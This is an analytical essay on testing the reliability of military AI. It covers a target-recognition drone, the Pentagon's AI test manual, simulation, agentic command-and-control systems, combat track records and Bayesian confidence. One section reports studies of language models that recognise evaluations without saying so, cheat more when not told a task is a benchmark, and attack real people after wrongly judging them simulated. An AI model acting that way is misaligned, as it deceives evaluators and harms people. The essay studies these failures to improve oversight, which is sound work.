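Some conditions change for reasons unrelated to the drone. Snow falls, the brigade moves into a forest, or the enemy buys a different model of tank. An enemy who studies the drone, however, looks for situations in which it goes wrong and creates more of them. The table uses invented figures to show the difference.

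| Situation | Wrongful attacks per 1,000 decisions | Expected share of decisions | Share after a move to forest | Share after the enemy adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the open, clear air | 0.2 | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| Vehicle half hidden by trees | 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Vehicle in dust or smoke | 3 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Tractor carrying a long pipe | 20 | 1% | 1% | 31% |
| **Wrongful attacks per 1,000 decisions overall** | | **0.81** | **1.13** | **6.75** |

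In every column, the drone performs the same in any given situation. The move to the forest raises its overall rate of wrongful attacks slightly above the limit of one in 1,000. In the last column, the enemy has noticed that the recogniser mistakes long pipes for gun barrels and has strapped drainpipes to tractors all along the front. The drone wastes warheads on the tractors and sometimes kills a farmer, and its overall rate of wrongful attacks is more than eight times what the service expected.

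Testers who have measured each situation separately can account for the forest by recalculating the average, without another flight. They cannot do that for an adapting enemy, since they don't know which situations he will create or how many. It is safer to plan with the failure rate in the worst situation he could arrange, which is at least 20 in 1,000 here. To look for such situations, the agency needs a red team, a group that plays the enemy and tries to fool the drone. If the team succeeds, the agency has found a definite weakness, but if it fails, the reason may be that the drone is robust or that the team didn't think of the right trick.

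The drone's error rate might be lower in its first week of use than in its tenth, because the enemy will have had little chance to study it, unless they have stolen the software. But smoke, decoys and camouflage netting work against many kinds of sensor, and an enemy can use them without knowing anything about this drone. Civilians near the front may also cover their cars with netting to hide them from drones, which makes the cars look more military.

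### The Pentagon's manual for testing AI

American rules address part of this problem. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It requires testers to define the operational space, meaning the range of conditions a system may face, and to explain why they expect it to perform as claimed across all of it. It distinguishes four kinds of dataset:

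- *Training data* teach the model. They can be real or synthetic (generated by computer), and nobody may use them to evaluate operational performance.
- *Validation data* come from the same population as the training data. Developers use them to check how learning is going and to adjust its settings.
- *Test data* show what the trained model can and cannot do. They may come from that same population, and developers and testers share them so that both evaluate the model in the same way.
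- *Independent test data* have no instance in common with the other three sets, and developers do not see them. They must represent operations, use existing scenarios such as those for defence planning, and allow for erroneous inputs. They also include conditions that are absent from the training data.

Only tests on independent data can show much about how a system will perform in a war, and requiring that the datasets share no instances is a weak way to keep them independent. Two frames of the same tank, filmed a second apart, count as different instances, but a model trained on one has practically been trained on the other. Testers would do better to separate the datasets by place, day and vehicle. Defence planning scenarios give everyone a common starting point, but they are forecasts, and the war may go differently.

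The independent data also have to be representative and contain many novel cases. If vehicles in heavy snow make up a tenth of the images but a hundredth of real decisions, the raw failure rate on the dataset is not the failure rate in use. Testers have to report the results for snow separately or give them less weight.

Test agencies must also define criteria for how much testing is adequate, and the manual offers two example measures. One is the diversity of the test data, or how far they differ from the training data. This measure can identify tests that repeat the training, but a dataset can also differ from the training data in ways unrelated to war. The other is whether the data contain the same combinations of features as the operational environment. Suppose the drone may meet five types of vehicle in four kinds of weather, on four kinds of terrain, with three kinds of concealment.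 That makes 240 combinations. A well-designed plan of 60 trials can include every pair of features at least once, but not every set of three, because vehicle, weather and terrain alone can combine in 80 ways. Testing each pair only once would also provide little information about how often the drone fails under those conditions.

The manual sets no threshold for either measure. The measure based on combinations also requires testers to know what the operational environment contains, and they don't know this before first use.

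The manual is more demanding about enemies. Live-fire testing must include "counter-AI techniques", such as poisoning (corrupting a model's data) and evasion (deceiving the system so that it gives wrong results). The drainpipes would be a form of evasion. Testers must therefore look for such tricks, though nobody can require them to find the one the enemy will use.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because the procedures for it are the most mature. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, or to generative AI, which includes language models. The manual therefore covers the drone's target recogniser, but it would not cover how the drone searches an area if developers used reinforcement learning to teach it that. It also excludes language-model planning tools and agents,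 even though it elsewhere tells testers to plan for "hallucinations", a fault of generative AI. The parent instruction on operational testing still applies to the excluded systems, so testers must test them but have no AI-specific procedure to follow. The department promised to extend the manual when suitable procedures mature.

The Pentagon apparently has not changed the parent instruction since December 2024, and there is no clear sign that it has replaced the manual, though the evidence is thin. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff, has entries up to April 2026 and lists no later change to the instruction. But it has never listed the manual, so it might not list a revision either. Changes seem likely. GAO reports that in May 2025 the Secretary ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to drop functions that the law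 does not require and to cut civilian staff. The November 2025 reorganisation also called for streamlined test requirements.

### Combining live and simulated tests

Testers who cannot stage enough real situations turn to simulation. The manual encourages them to combine three kinds of testing. In live testing, real people use real equipment. In virtual testing, real people operate simulated equipment, as in a flight simulator. In constructive testing, a computer simulates both the people and the equipment.

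A test can combine real equipment, simulators and computer-generated forces. A real drone flies over the range while a crew in a simulator controls a virtual one, and a computer generates an enemy column of 40 vehicles and inserts it into the real drone's video. Testers can then see what happens when the drone loses its satellite navigation beside a crowded village, without endangering anyone. The Department of Defense wants testers to use such combinations for rare and dangerous conditions, and to find out how systems fail. However, the inserted vehicles are not filmed through the drone's lens, so the test may miss errors caused by glare, dirt or vibration.

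GAO compared the department's rules with the practice of leading companies, which test repeatedly during development using digital twins, or virtual copies of a product. It found that the test policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely omitted such practices.

Before using a simulator as evidence, the department has to verify, validate and accredit it. Verification checks that the program does what its designers intended. Validation checks how accurately it represents the real world for the purpose in question, and accreditation is the official decision to accept it for that purpose. (Validation here has nothing to do with the validation data used in training.)

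Validating the simulator is circular. The service needs a simulator because it has no data from real operations, but testers need that data to find out whether the simulator is accurate. They compare it with range trials instead, and then use it to predict what will happen in conditions that the range did not contain, where they cannot check its predictions.

Even on the range, live trials are a weak check on the simulator. If it predicts one wrongful attack in 10,000 decisions, 60 live trials without a wrongful attack are consistent with that prediction, but they would also be fairly consistent with a prediction of one in 100. Confirming that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take 2,995 live trials, and the simulator was supposed to make that many unnecessary.

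Testers can avoid part of this circularity by validating the simulator piece by piece. In peacetime, they can compare its flight model with real flights, and its images with photographs of vehicles under nets, in snow or in smoke. They don't have to simulate the recogniser, because they can run the real software on simulated images. The main things left unchecked are the mix of situations and the enemy's behaviour. Testers of American missile interceptors have the same difficulty.

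### What 20,000 simulated engagements add

Suppose the agency runs 20,000 simulated engagements, each with one decision, and the drone makes no wrongful attack in them or in its 60 live trials. The simulator is accurate except that it contains no vehicles under camouflage netting. In the coming war, one decision in ten will involve netting, which will cover civilian cars and tractors as well as tanks. The recogniser may have learned to associate netting with military vehicles.

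An analyst who pooled all 20,060 results would calculate an upper bound on the failure probability of 0.00015 at 95 per cent confidence, comfortably inside the limit of 0.001. That is a mistake, because no simulated engagement tested the drone on netting. Let a be the drone's failure probability without netting and b its failure probability with it. Overall,

p = 0.9a + 0.1b

If the simulated engagements are independent, they show that a is below 0.00015, but they put no limit on b. If the agency drew the 60 live trials at random from the true profile, about six involved netting, and p could still be as high as 4.9 per cent even with no wrongful decisions in the 60. That would happen if the drone almost never went wrong without netting but made a wrongful decision in nearly half the cases with it. The simulation therefore does not lower the upper bound on p set by the live trials.

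If the range had no netting either, b could be 100 per cent, and the overall failure probability could be about 10 per cent.

Testers who know about the gap can still use the simulation to decide where live trials are not needed. They could then use all 60 live trials on vehicles under netting. If the drone passed them all, b would be below 4.9 per cent and the overall failure probability below about 0.5 per cent, a tenfold improvement but still five times the limit. To meet the limit, b has to be below 1 per cent, which takes 299 live trials without a failure instead of 2,995. A good simulator could reduce the number of live trials by about nine-tenths, provided that it is accurate about everything except netting and that one in ten is the right share for vehicles under netting.

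A gap between the tests and the first real use is most dangerous when nobody has noticed it. If the drone makes a wrongful decision in one netting case in 20, its overall rate of wrongful decisions is five in 1,000, or five times the limit. Sixty live trials drawn from the true profile would have a 74 per cent chance of producing no wrongful decisions, and the pooled calculation would put the upper bound on the rate at about a thirtieth of its true value.

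Simulated failures are usually more informative than simulated successes. If a drone attacks a simulated tractor at dusk, testers can put a real tractor on the range at dusk and see whether the drone attacks it too. A simulated run without failures might mean that the drone is good, or only that the simulator is too easy.

### Agents in command and control

A profile describes situations that mostly come to the system from outside. It is poorly suited to AI agents, which plan and act through other software, because they partly determine what they will encounter. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined how much existing tests can establish about agents in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. Command and control is the work of directing forces, such as tracking units, planning operations and allocating resources. In June 2026 the Department of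 War launched Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised to test it rigorously.

The team screened 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. It counted a practice only if the source made clear what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. The practices cover eight subjects, including robustness, security and teamwork between people and machines, and three stages: testing components, testing the integrated system and monitoring it after deployment. The team also interviewed about a dozen specialists. It then examined what each method assumes about the system under test and grouped the eight assumptions it found into four clusters.

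| Cluster | What established tests assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample from each | Agents put together new actions as they work |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Agents select which sources to query |
| Specifiability | The set of connected systems is fixed before deployment | Agents can gain tools and subagents later |
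| Stability | Repeated trials are independent and come from one stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new version |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | Agents reorder priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | One agent's free text becomes another's input |
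| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and intervene in time | Agents can act faster, and on more matters, than one person can follow |

One of the study's scenarios shows how testing a sample from each class of behaviour can miss a dangerous action. A system that allocates forces proposes two transfers. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before it begins. Because both transfers reassign a unit, a tester might put them in the same class, test the harmless one and never see the dangerous one.

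In another scenario, an agent keeps a picture of the ships in an area in memory and passes it from one watch to the next. The officer coming on duty cannot tell which parts are real sightings and which are the agent's own inferences. With this accumulated memory, the agent behaves differently than it did in testing, but its version number has not changed, so nothing prompts a new test.

Testing models separately can also miss dangers that arise when they are used together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which attackers obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, although each model alone complied less than 3 per cent of the time. The attackers chose the combination deliberately, so the 43 per cent figure is not an estimate for a military planning system.

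For the first three clusters, the team identified ten claims that a service would want to make and looked for evidence that could support them. It left out supervisability because assessing it requires experiments with human operators and a stable measure of the system's performance.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded mission: the agent is trusted only for a stated role and context | Scenarios sampled from a declared range of conditions, as for driverless cars | War is harder to specify than road traffic, and has an enemy |
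| Correct path: testers can spot a bad plan behind an acceptable answer | Step-by-step review of the agent's actions | Labelling is costly, and automated judges make errors |
| Executable constraints: software checks high-consequence actions before they happen | Formal rules that block forbidden actions | Mission goals in ordinary language are vaguer than formal rules |
| Discrimination: testers can tell changed behaviour from noise | Repeated runs from the same starting state, then monitoring | A good average can hide instability on single tasks |
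| Diagnosis: testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was warranted | Logs, replayed runs, experiments that alter the memory | Logs show what was involved, not what caused the change |
| Correction: authorised corrections reach everything they affect in time | Tracking which decisions relied on which records | Harm can spread before every copy is updated |
| Composition: testers can measure and explain how the whole differs from its parts | The same scenarios with agents arranged differently, and attacks on the whole system | Tests cover only the chosen scenarios |
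| Interfaces: testers can observe what passes between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | Standard ways to record handovers are still emerging |
| Attribution and propagation: testers can trace a failure to its origin | Deliberately inserted faults | Format checks miss well-formed but false content |
| Emergence: testers can detect new capabilities or goals | Monitoring for gradual changes in behaviour | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

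Tests of AI agents have some severe limitations. Using one language model to judge another's actions would make step-by-step review affordable, but in the first test of this method with expert labels, no model judged well across all types of task. Changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same could raise the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Results also vary between runs. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than this ordinary variation.

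Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support a broad claim about how a whole agentic system will behave in the field. They think that, once mature, the methods could support narrower claims about a bounded mission, the correctness of the agent's steps, rules enforced while it runs, and the measured variation between runs. Some of the evidence would have to come from monitoring after deployment, so the decision to field the system would have to be kept under review.

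Enforced rules are probably the most useful of these before first use, because they depend least on a forecast of the war. A rule that no agent may reassign a unit without an officer's approval works the same way in a campaign nobody foresaw. The drone could have a similar rule against attacking outside its marked area, which would hold in snow or dust as long as the drone could determine its position. But no such rule can stop it from attacking a tractor it has misidentified as a tank.

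The study tested no agents, so its conclusion rests on reasoning about agents and testing methods. Classified programmes may already have better methods, and many of the proposed remedies are recent and untried in command and control. A service could also make several of the testing assumptions hold again by restricting the agent, for instance by erasing its memory after each session and fixing its list of tools. The agent would then be easier to test, but it could no longer do its intended job of tracking the situation at sea from one watch to the next.

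### Models that recognise a test

Some recent language models often consider that they may be under test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Newer models may be even harder to check, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

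A model's ability to distinguish tests from real use matters if it changes the model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs of one task, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt stated that the task was part of a benchmark. If a planning tool broke the rules in 1 per cent of the runs it identified as tests and 5 per cent of the others, and it identified every trial as a test, testers would measure a rate of about 1 per cent however many trials they ran. The drone's recogniser only labels images, so it does not have this problem.

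A model can also mistake real life for a test. During a security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found in replications that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to think that nothing is real. This advice is sound for armed forces because staff exercises imitate war closely, and a model that mistakes a war for another exercise could repeat in the war what it did in the test.

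## What counts as a track record and when it transfers

Evidence from real use avoids the question of whether a test resembles war. If the drone had already made 2,995 attack decisions in battle, all of them right, nobody would need to argue about whether the camouflage netting on the test range was realistic. Before first use it has made none, so the service will probably look at what similar weapons have done in recent wars.

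A track record is a count of real uses with known outcomes, for a known version of a system under known conditions. Without the total number of uses, ten mistakes could be ten in 100 or ten in a million. For the drone, the count must include the times it held fire, since those are decisions too. Someone has to check the outcome of every use or of a random sample. The version matters because retraining the recogniser may change which vehicles it gets wrong.

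A long track record may include few decisions made in the conditions that matter most. Suppose a drone has made 9,000 decisions without a failure in clear weather and 100 in snow. By the zero-failure formula, its failure probability could be as high as about one in 3,000 in clear weather and 3 per cent in snow. *CUBICS* (2026), a proposed method for assessing learned components in vehicles, therefore estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation.

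### Targeting in the Iran campaign

The American and Israeli attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 was the heaviest use of AI-supported targeting so far. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining intelligence and finding targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes.

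These figures count strikes and would be the same whether the targeting was good or bad. If one strike in 1,000 hit something it should not have, about 14 of the 13,500 strikes would be wrongful, and if one in 20 did, 675 would be. Speed and scale are easy to confuse with reliability. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders have confused them with military victory.

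To judge Maven, an evaluator would need to know how many targets it recommended, how many of those analysts rejected, and what each target actually was. If analysts rejected most of the bad recommendations, the strikes would have a lower error rate than the software. If they approved nearly everything, the two error rates would be similar. The evaluator should not assume that analysts caught the errors. At a hearing in September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

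Another difficulty is knowing which version of a system a track record covers. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven. Both product names cover many versions, so a record under those names may combine several systems that behave differently.

Outside investigators have checked a few outcomes, most prominently the strike on a primary school in Minab. *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted the school among the targets of "indiscriminate attacks" by the United States. The mission put the death toll at 157, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), which also cites a Bloomberg report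 that Maven had recommended the site. Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case (*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, 2026). In late October the Pentagon had still not published its own inquiry, and the AI's part in the decision was unresolved. So even after an investigation, it is unclear whether to count Minab as an error of the software, the data or the people.

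Investigators looked at Minab because so many people died there. Cases chosen this way can reveal a fault but not an error rate, which a random sample could provide. If independent investigators examined 299 of the campaign's 13,500 strikes, chosen at random, and found no wrongful attacks, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that less than about 1 per cent of all the strikes were wrongful. That would be a track record for Maven and its human staff working together.

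Older evidence on Maven has similar gaps. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after American forces introduced Maven there in December 2017, and found no evidence that the AI reduced it. These findings weaken claims that the technology is already proven, but they do not show that Maven caused the rise. Commanders may have changed other things at the same time, and the number of strikes that Maven aided in Iraq and Syria is still classified.

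Shabibi also describes a 2019 American raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. Helicopters attacked it, killing two men and blowing off the arm of a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Someone compiling a track record would score this detection as a success if they accepted the military's account, but as a serious failure if they accepted the survivor's.

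Commanders' praise is weaker evidence still. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) takes the quote in its title from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command. He may well be right, and testers should find out what the tool did. But an evaluator would need a number rather than "a lot", and would also need to know how often the tool failed.

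### Drones in Ukraine

The numbers from Ukraine are larger. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that drones account for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 Russian targets in June 2026.

A count of hits leaves out the drones that lost their signal, missed, or struck the wrong thing. It also combines different kinds of guidance. A human pilot flies many of these drones all the way to the target, so their record largely reflects how the pilots performed. In others, software takes over for the final approach if jamming cuts the link, but the pilot has already chosen the target. The service needs to know whether its drone's software can tell a tank from a tractor, and even 100,000 perfect final approaches would be no evidence of that.

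One Russian drone provides almost the opposite kind of evidence. On 6 July 2026, a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage from this and other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found an Nvidia computer module in the wreckage, with its object-recognition software unencrypted and still readable.

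Here the investigators know the outcome, the place and even the software version. They do not know how many times Russia has launched drones with this software or what happened on the other flights. They cannot tell from one crash whether such a drone fails on every flight or on one flight in 100. It is also unclear whether the software failed at all. It may have correctly recognised the petrol station it was searching for, and a steering fault may then have sent the drone into the wall.

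### Proven in use

Engineers use a "proven in use" argument to carry a record over from one system or setting to another. Schäbe and Braband (2015) explain in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* that people need such arguments when a product with a service history moves to an environment it wasn't developed for.

Some safety standards specify how much history is enough. For the two highest safety levels, the European railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years of experience with different equipment. Schäbe and Braband note that the standard gives no further explanation. By the zero-failure formula, a million hours without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about three per million hours. The car standard ISO 26262 limits the incident rate instead. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*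 (2018) gives limits ranging from 1,000 incidents per billion hours at the lowest safety level to one per billion at the highest. Showing that a system meets the strictest limit would take about three billion hours without an incident. A million cars driven for an hour a day would reach that in about eight years, but a few hundred military drones flown for the same time each day would need thousands of years.

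The drone's own limit is much easier to reach, since 2,995 decisions at five an hour take about 600 flying hours. Suppose the service already flies an older drone with the same recogniser, which asks a person to confirm every target. It has made 5,000 recommendations over the steppe, and checks found no wrongful ones. That is more than enough use, so the argument depends on whether the record transfers.

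A track record transfers only if the two systems are similar in the ways that affect failure. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a new diagnostic tool with the same model architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. The developers infer that the new tool is safe because only the interface differs. This inference is weaker than it looks because a confusing interface can make people misuse good software. The new drone's lack of human confirmation is an even larger difference. The old drone's record is useful only if its logs include the recogniser's recommendations before anyone corrected them, and the crews did not steer the drone away from confusing scenes.

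For a track record to transfer, the new environment also has to be the same as the old one, or at least no harder. The standard cautionary example is the Ariane 5 rocket. Engineers reused part of the guidance software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. A number became too large for the program to store, and the rocket broke up on its first flight in 1996. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes the defect as certain to cause the loss of the mission, and adds that a single realistic test would have revealed it. Sixty trials are therefore very useful for checking whether a transferred track record is badly wrong.

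Finally, updates must do no harm. The strict version of the rule allows no updates, so nobody has to judge whether one does harm. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that the compiled software and the processor must be identical to those that produced the track record, so a retrained recogniser has to start a new one.

A looser approach gives partial credit for runs in the old context. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an assessor of a driverless car states how confident they are that its failure probability is no worse in the new context than in the old one. In the worked example this confidence is 90 per cent, partly because adverse situations are rarer in the new context (9 per cent of cases instead of 14). After 200 clean runs in the new context, the assessor is 84.4 per cent confident that the car meets its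 requirement. Adding 1,000 clean runs from the old context raises this to about 89.9 per cent, and further runs there add very little. A service moving its drone from open steppe to forest would struggle to justify even this much credit, because it expects the new conditions to be harder.

### The least favourable prior

A borrowed record, a good development process and results on stored photographs can all give an assessor some confidence before the live trials begin. Bayesian methods can combine that confidence with the trial results, but hardly anyone can honestly specify a complete prior. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, proposed a way around this, now known as conservative Bayesian inference. For the drone, it works as follows:

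1. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for instance 90 per cent confidence that the drone is free of faults and so would never attack wrongfully. They say nothing about how bad the drone might be otherwise.
2. The analyst considers every prior that fits this statement. The other 10 per cent could be concentrated at any failure probability above zero, or spread out in any way.
3. The analyst updates each of these priors with the 60 clean trials and works out the chance that the next decision is wrongful.
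4. The analyst reports the highest result.

There are infinitely many priors to consider, but Bishop and colleagues prove that the least favourable one puts all of the unspecified 10 per cent on a single failure probability, z. The chance that the next decision is wrongful is then

0.1 × z(1 − z)⁶⁰ / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − z)⁶⁰]

If z is large, a faulty drone would almost certainly have failed during the trials, and if z is tiny, it rarely does harm, so the worst value lies in between, at about 0.017. A faulty drone with this z still has a 36 per cent chance of passing all 60 trials, so passing them lowers the probability that the drone is faulty only from 10 to about 3.8 per cent. Multiplying 0.038 by 0.017 gives a worst-case expected failure probability of about 0.00065. Before the trials, the worst case was 0.1, because a faulty drone might have attacked wrongfully every time.

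If the assessor is only 50 per cent confident that the drone is free of faults, the worst value of z is about 0.021 and the result is about 0.0046.

The figure of 0.00065 is below the drone's limit of 0.001, but it does not show that 60 trials are enough, because most of the reassurance comes from the 90 per cent confidence that the assessor had before the trials. The service may also want to know how confident it can be that the drone meets its limit. This requires a different prior because, as Salako and Muhammad emphasise, a prior is conservative only in relation to a particular claim. The least favourable prior for this claim puts the remaining 10 per cent just above 0.001, where a drone has a 94 per cent chance of completing all 60 trials without a failure. The trials then raise confidence from 90 to only 90.5 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take 747 clean trials, or 2,943 for an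 assessor who started at 50 per cent.

| Belief before the trials | Worst-case expected failure probability after 60 clean trials | Worst-case confidence that the drone meets its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sure that it has no faults | 0.00065 | 90.5% |
| 50% sure that it has no faults | 0.0046 | 51.5% |
| 90% sure that it fails at most 1 time in 10,000 | 0.00075 | 90.5% |
| 90% sure that it fails at most 1 time in 1,000 | 0.0016 | 90% |
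| 50% sure that it fails at most 1 time in 1,000 | 0.0056 | 50% |

### Why a recogniser has faults

Some programs may be free of faults. Bertolino and Strigini think that claiming this with more than 90 per cent confidence can be plausible when a program is very simple, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, and people have checked it thoroughly. It can also be plausible when a formal proof rules out one specific kind of failure. They suggest supporting such claims with statistics on how many similar programs by the same developers turned out to have no defects.

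A learned recogniser fails this test badly. It approximates an unknown rule from a finite set of pictures, and sometimes a picture does not contain the answer, as when a tank and a tractor under the same netting look identical at dusk. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites a comparison of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets, in which errors persisted throughout. If the service asked the drone's developers how many of their earlier recognisers had never made a mistake, the answer would surely be none. A single wrongful attack in the trials would also disprove the claim, and the assessor would have stated no other belief to fall back on.

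The natural replacement is a belief that the failure probability is probably small, as in the last three rows of the table. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that it is at most 0.001 gets a worst-case expected value of 0.0016, which is above the limit. No number of clean trials can bring this value below 0.001, because the least favourable prior puts all of the 90 per cent at exactly 0.001. To get under the limit, the assessor needs confidence in a stricter figure, such as one in 10,000. Results on stored photographs and in simulation might support that, if the photographs and the simulator are realistic. Without live trials, the assessor would have to be 99.91 per cent sure that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000 before treating it as no worse than one in 1,000.

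It may still be reasonable to be confident that some parts of the drone are free from faults. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) recommends pairing learned software with simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The check that stops the drone from attacking outside its marked area could be such a subsystem, because it only compares a position with a boundary. The recogniser used inside the area needs the weaker prior.

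### When clean runs lower confidence

An assessor who suspects that failures cluster can eventually become less confident during a long run without failures, and for the drone the drop in confidence could be large.

Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the drone meets its limit of at most one failure in 10,000 decisions. The assessor also sees a 5 per cent chance that the drone is slightly worse than this limit and that its failures cluster, so that it fails either throughout a test or not at all. On the least favourable prior, confidence that the drone meets its limit rises to about 93 per cent after about 2,000 simulated runs without a failure, then falls to 87 per cent after 10,000 and 47 per cent after 30,000. It falls because a drone that really failed once in 10,000 decisions would probably fail at least once in 30,000 runs, whereas the clustered drone would have a 99.9 per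 cent chance of passing them all.

Salako and Zhao find that confidence does not fall towards zero if the assessor thinks the software may be free of faults, because a faultless system would also never fail. This is another reason the choice between the two kinds of prior matters so much. They also find that confidence can recover when a few isolated failures occur. If the drone fails once and then succeeds on the next run, its failures cannot be completely clustered, and the failure shows that the test can catch a mistake. Testers can also get some of this reassurance by planting known errors and checking that the scoring detects them.

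### What the log has to record

The value of a track record is limited by the quality of its log. In a study published in August 2026, Salako and Muhammad examined what happens when the log lacks detail. In their study, a classifier in a driverless car decides whether to intervene in the driving. It can intervene when it should not (a false positive) or fail to intervene when it should (a false negative). A detailed log records which kind of error occurred, while a coarse log records only that there was an error. For the drone, the two kinds would be attacking a tractor and ignoring a tank.

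When there are no errors, the two logs support the same conclusions, so recording the drone's 60 clean trials coarsely loses nothing. The conclusions can differ after the first error. The researchers imagined an assessor who had reached 95 per cent confidence after a long clean run, saw one error, and wanted to know how many more clean decisions would restore that confidence. A finite number was always enough with the coarse log, but with the detailed log it was possible that no number would be enough.

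A more detailed log can prevent confidence from ever recovering if the assessor knows only that the classifier's total error rate cannot be zero. For all they know, a good classifier makes only one kind of error. If the drone attacks a tractor, the most sceptical reading is that a good drone would never have done so and that this one is therefore bad, and no number of later successes can refute that. If the assessor also has evidence that even good classifiers occasionally make each kind of error, confidence can recover, but slowly. In one example, recovery took about ten trillion further clean decisions, roughly 1,000 times as many as with the coarse log.

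An analyst who uses the least favourable prior on a coarse log may therefore think the result is cautious when it is too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to repeat the calculation for every possible split of the errors between the two types and keep the lowest confidence. Their numbers come from invented scenarios with extremely strict requirements, so they do not show how large the effect would be for a real weapon. But recording the type of each error costs almost nothing compared with a live trial.

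The study assumes that somebody can reliably determine what the right decision would have been, which may be the hardest part in war. When a car brakes and nothing happens, investigators have to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not braked. When a drone attacks a vehicle, it may destroy the evidence of what the vehicle was, and when it holds fire, the vehicle drives away. To allow later checks, the drone would have to save, for each decision, its images, its software version and the conditions, and transmit them before impact.

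### Building a record in stages

A service can also create a record by starting with limited use. Salako and Muhammad describe 2022 work by Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini on "confidence bootstrapping" for driverless cars. The operator begins with a small amount of driving and uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a lower bound on the chance of operating without a failure for a limited future period. As safe driving accumulates, the bound rises and the operator can justify a longer period or a larger fleet.

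Suppose the service allows the drone another batch of decisions only if the worst-case chance of completing the batch without a wrongful attack is at least 95 per cent. If the assessor was 90 per cent sure before the trials that the drone had no faults, 60 clean trials would justify a first batch of 187 real decisions. If each batch was clean, the next two could be 772 and 3,186 decisions, each about three times as large as the whole record before it. An assessor who was only 50 per cent sure before the trials could justify just 12 decisions after them.

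Under the more realistic prior, the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the failure probability is at most 0.001. No batch can then exceed 51 decisions, because a drone that fails once in 1,000 decisions has about a 5 per cent chance of failing at least once in 51. To allow larger batches, the service could accept a higher risk per batch or find evidence for a stricter prior. It could also have a person confirm each target in the early batches, so that the recogniser builds up a record while somebody can still stop its mistakes.

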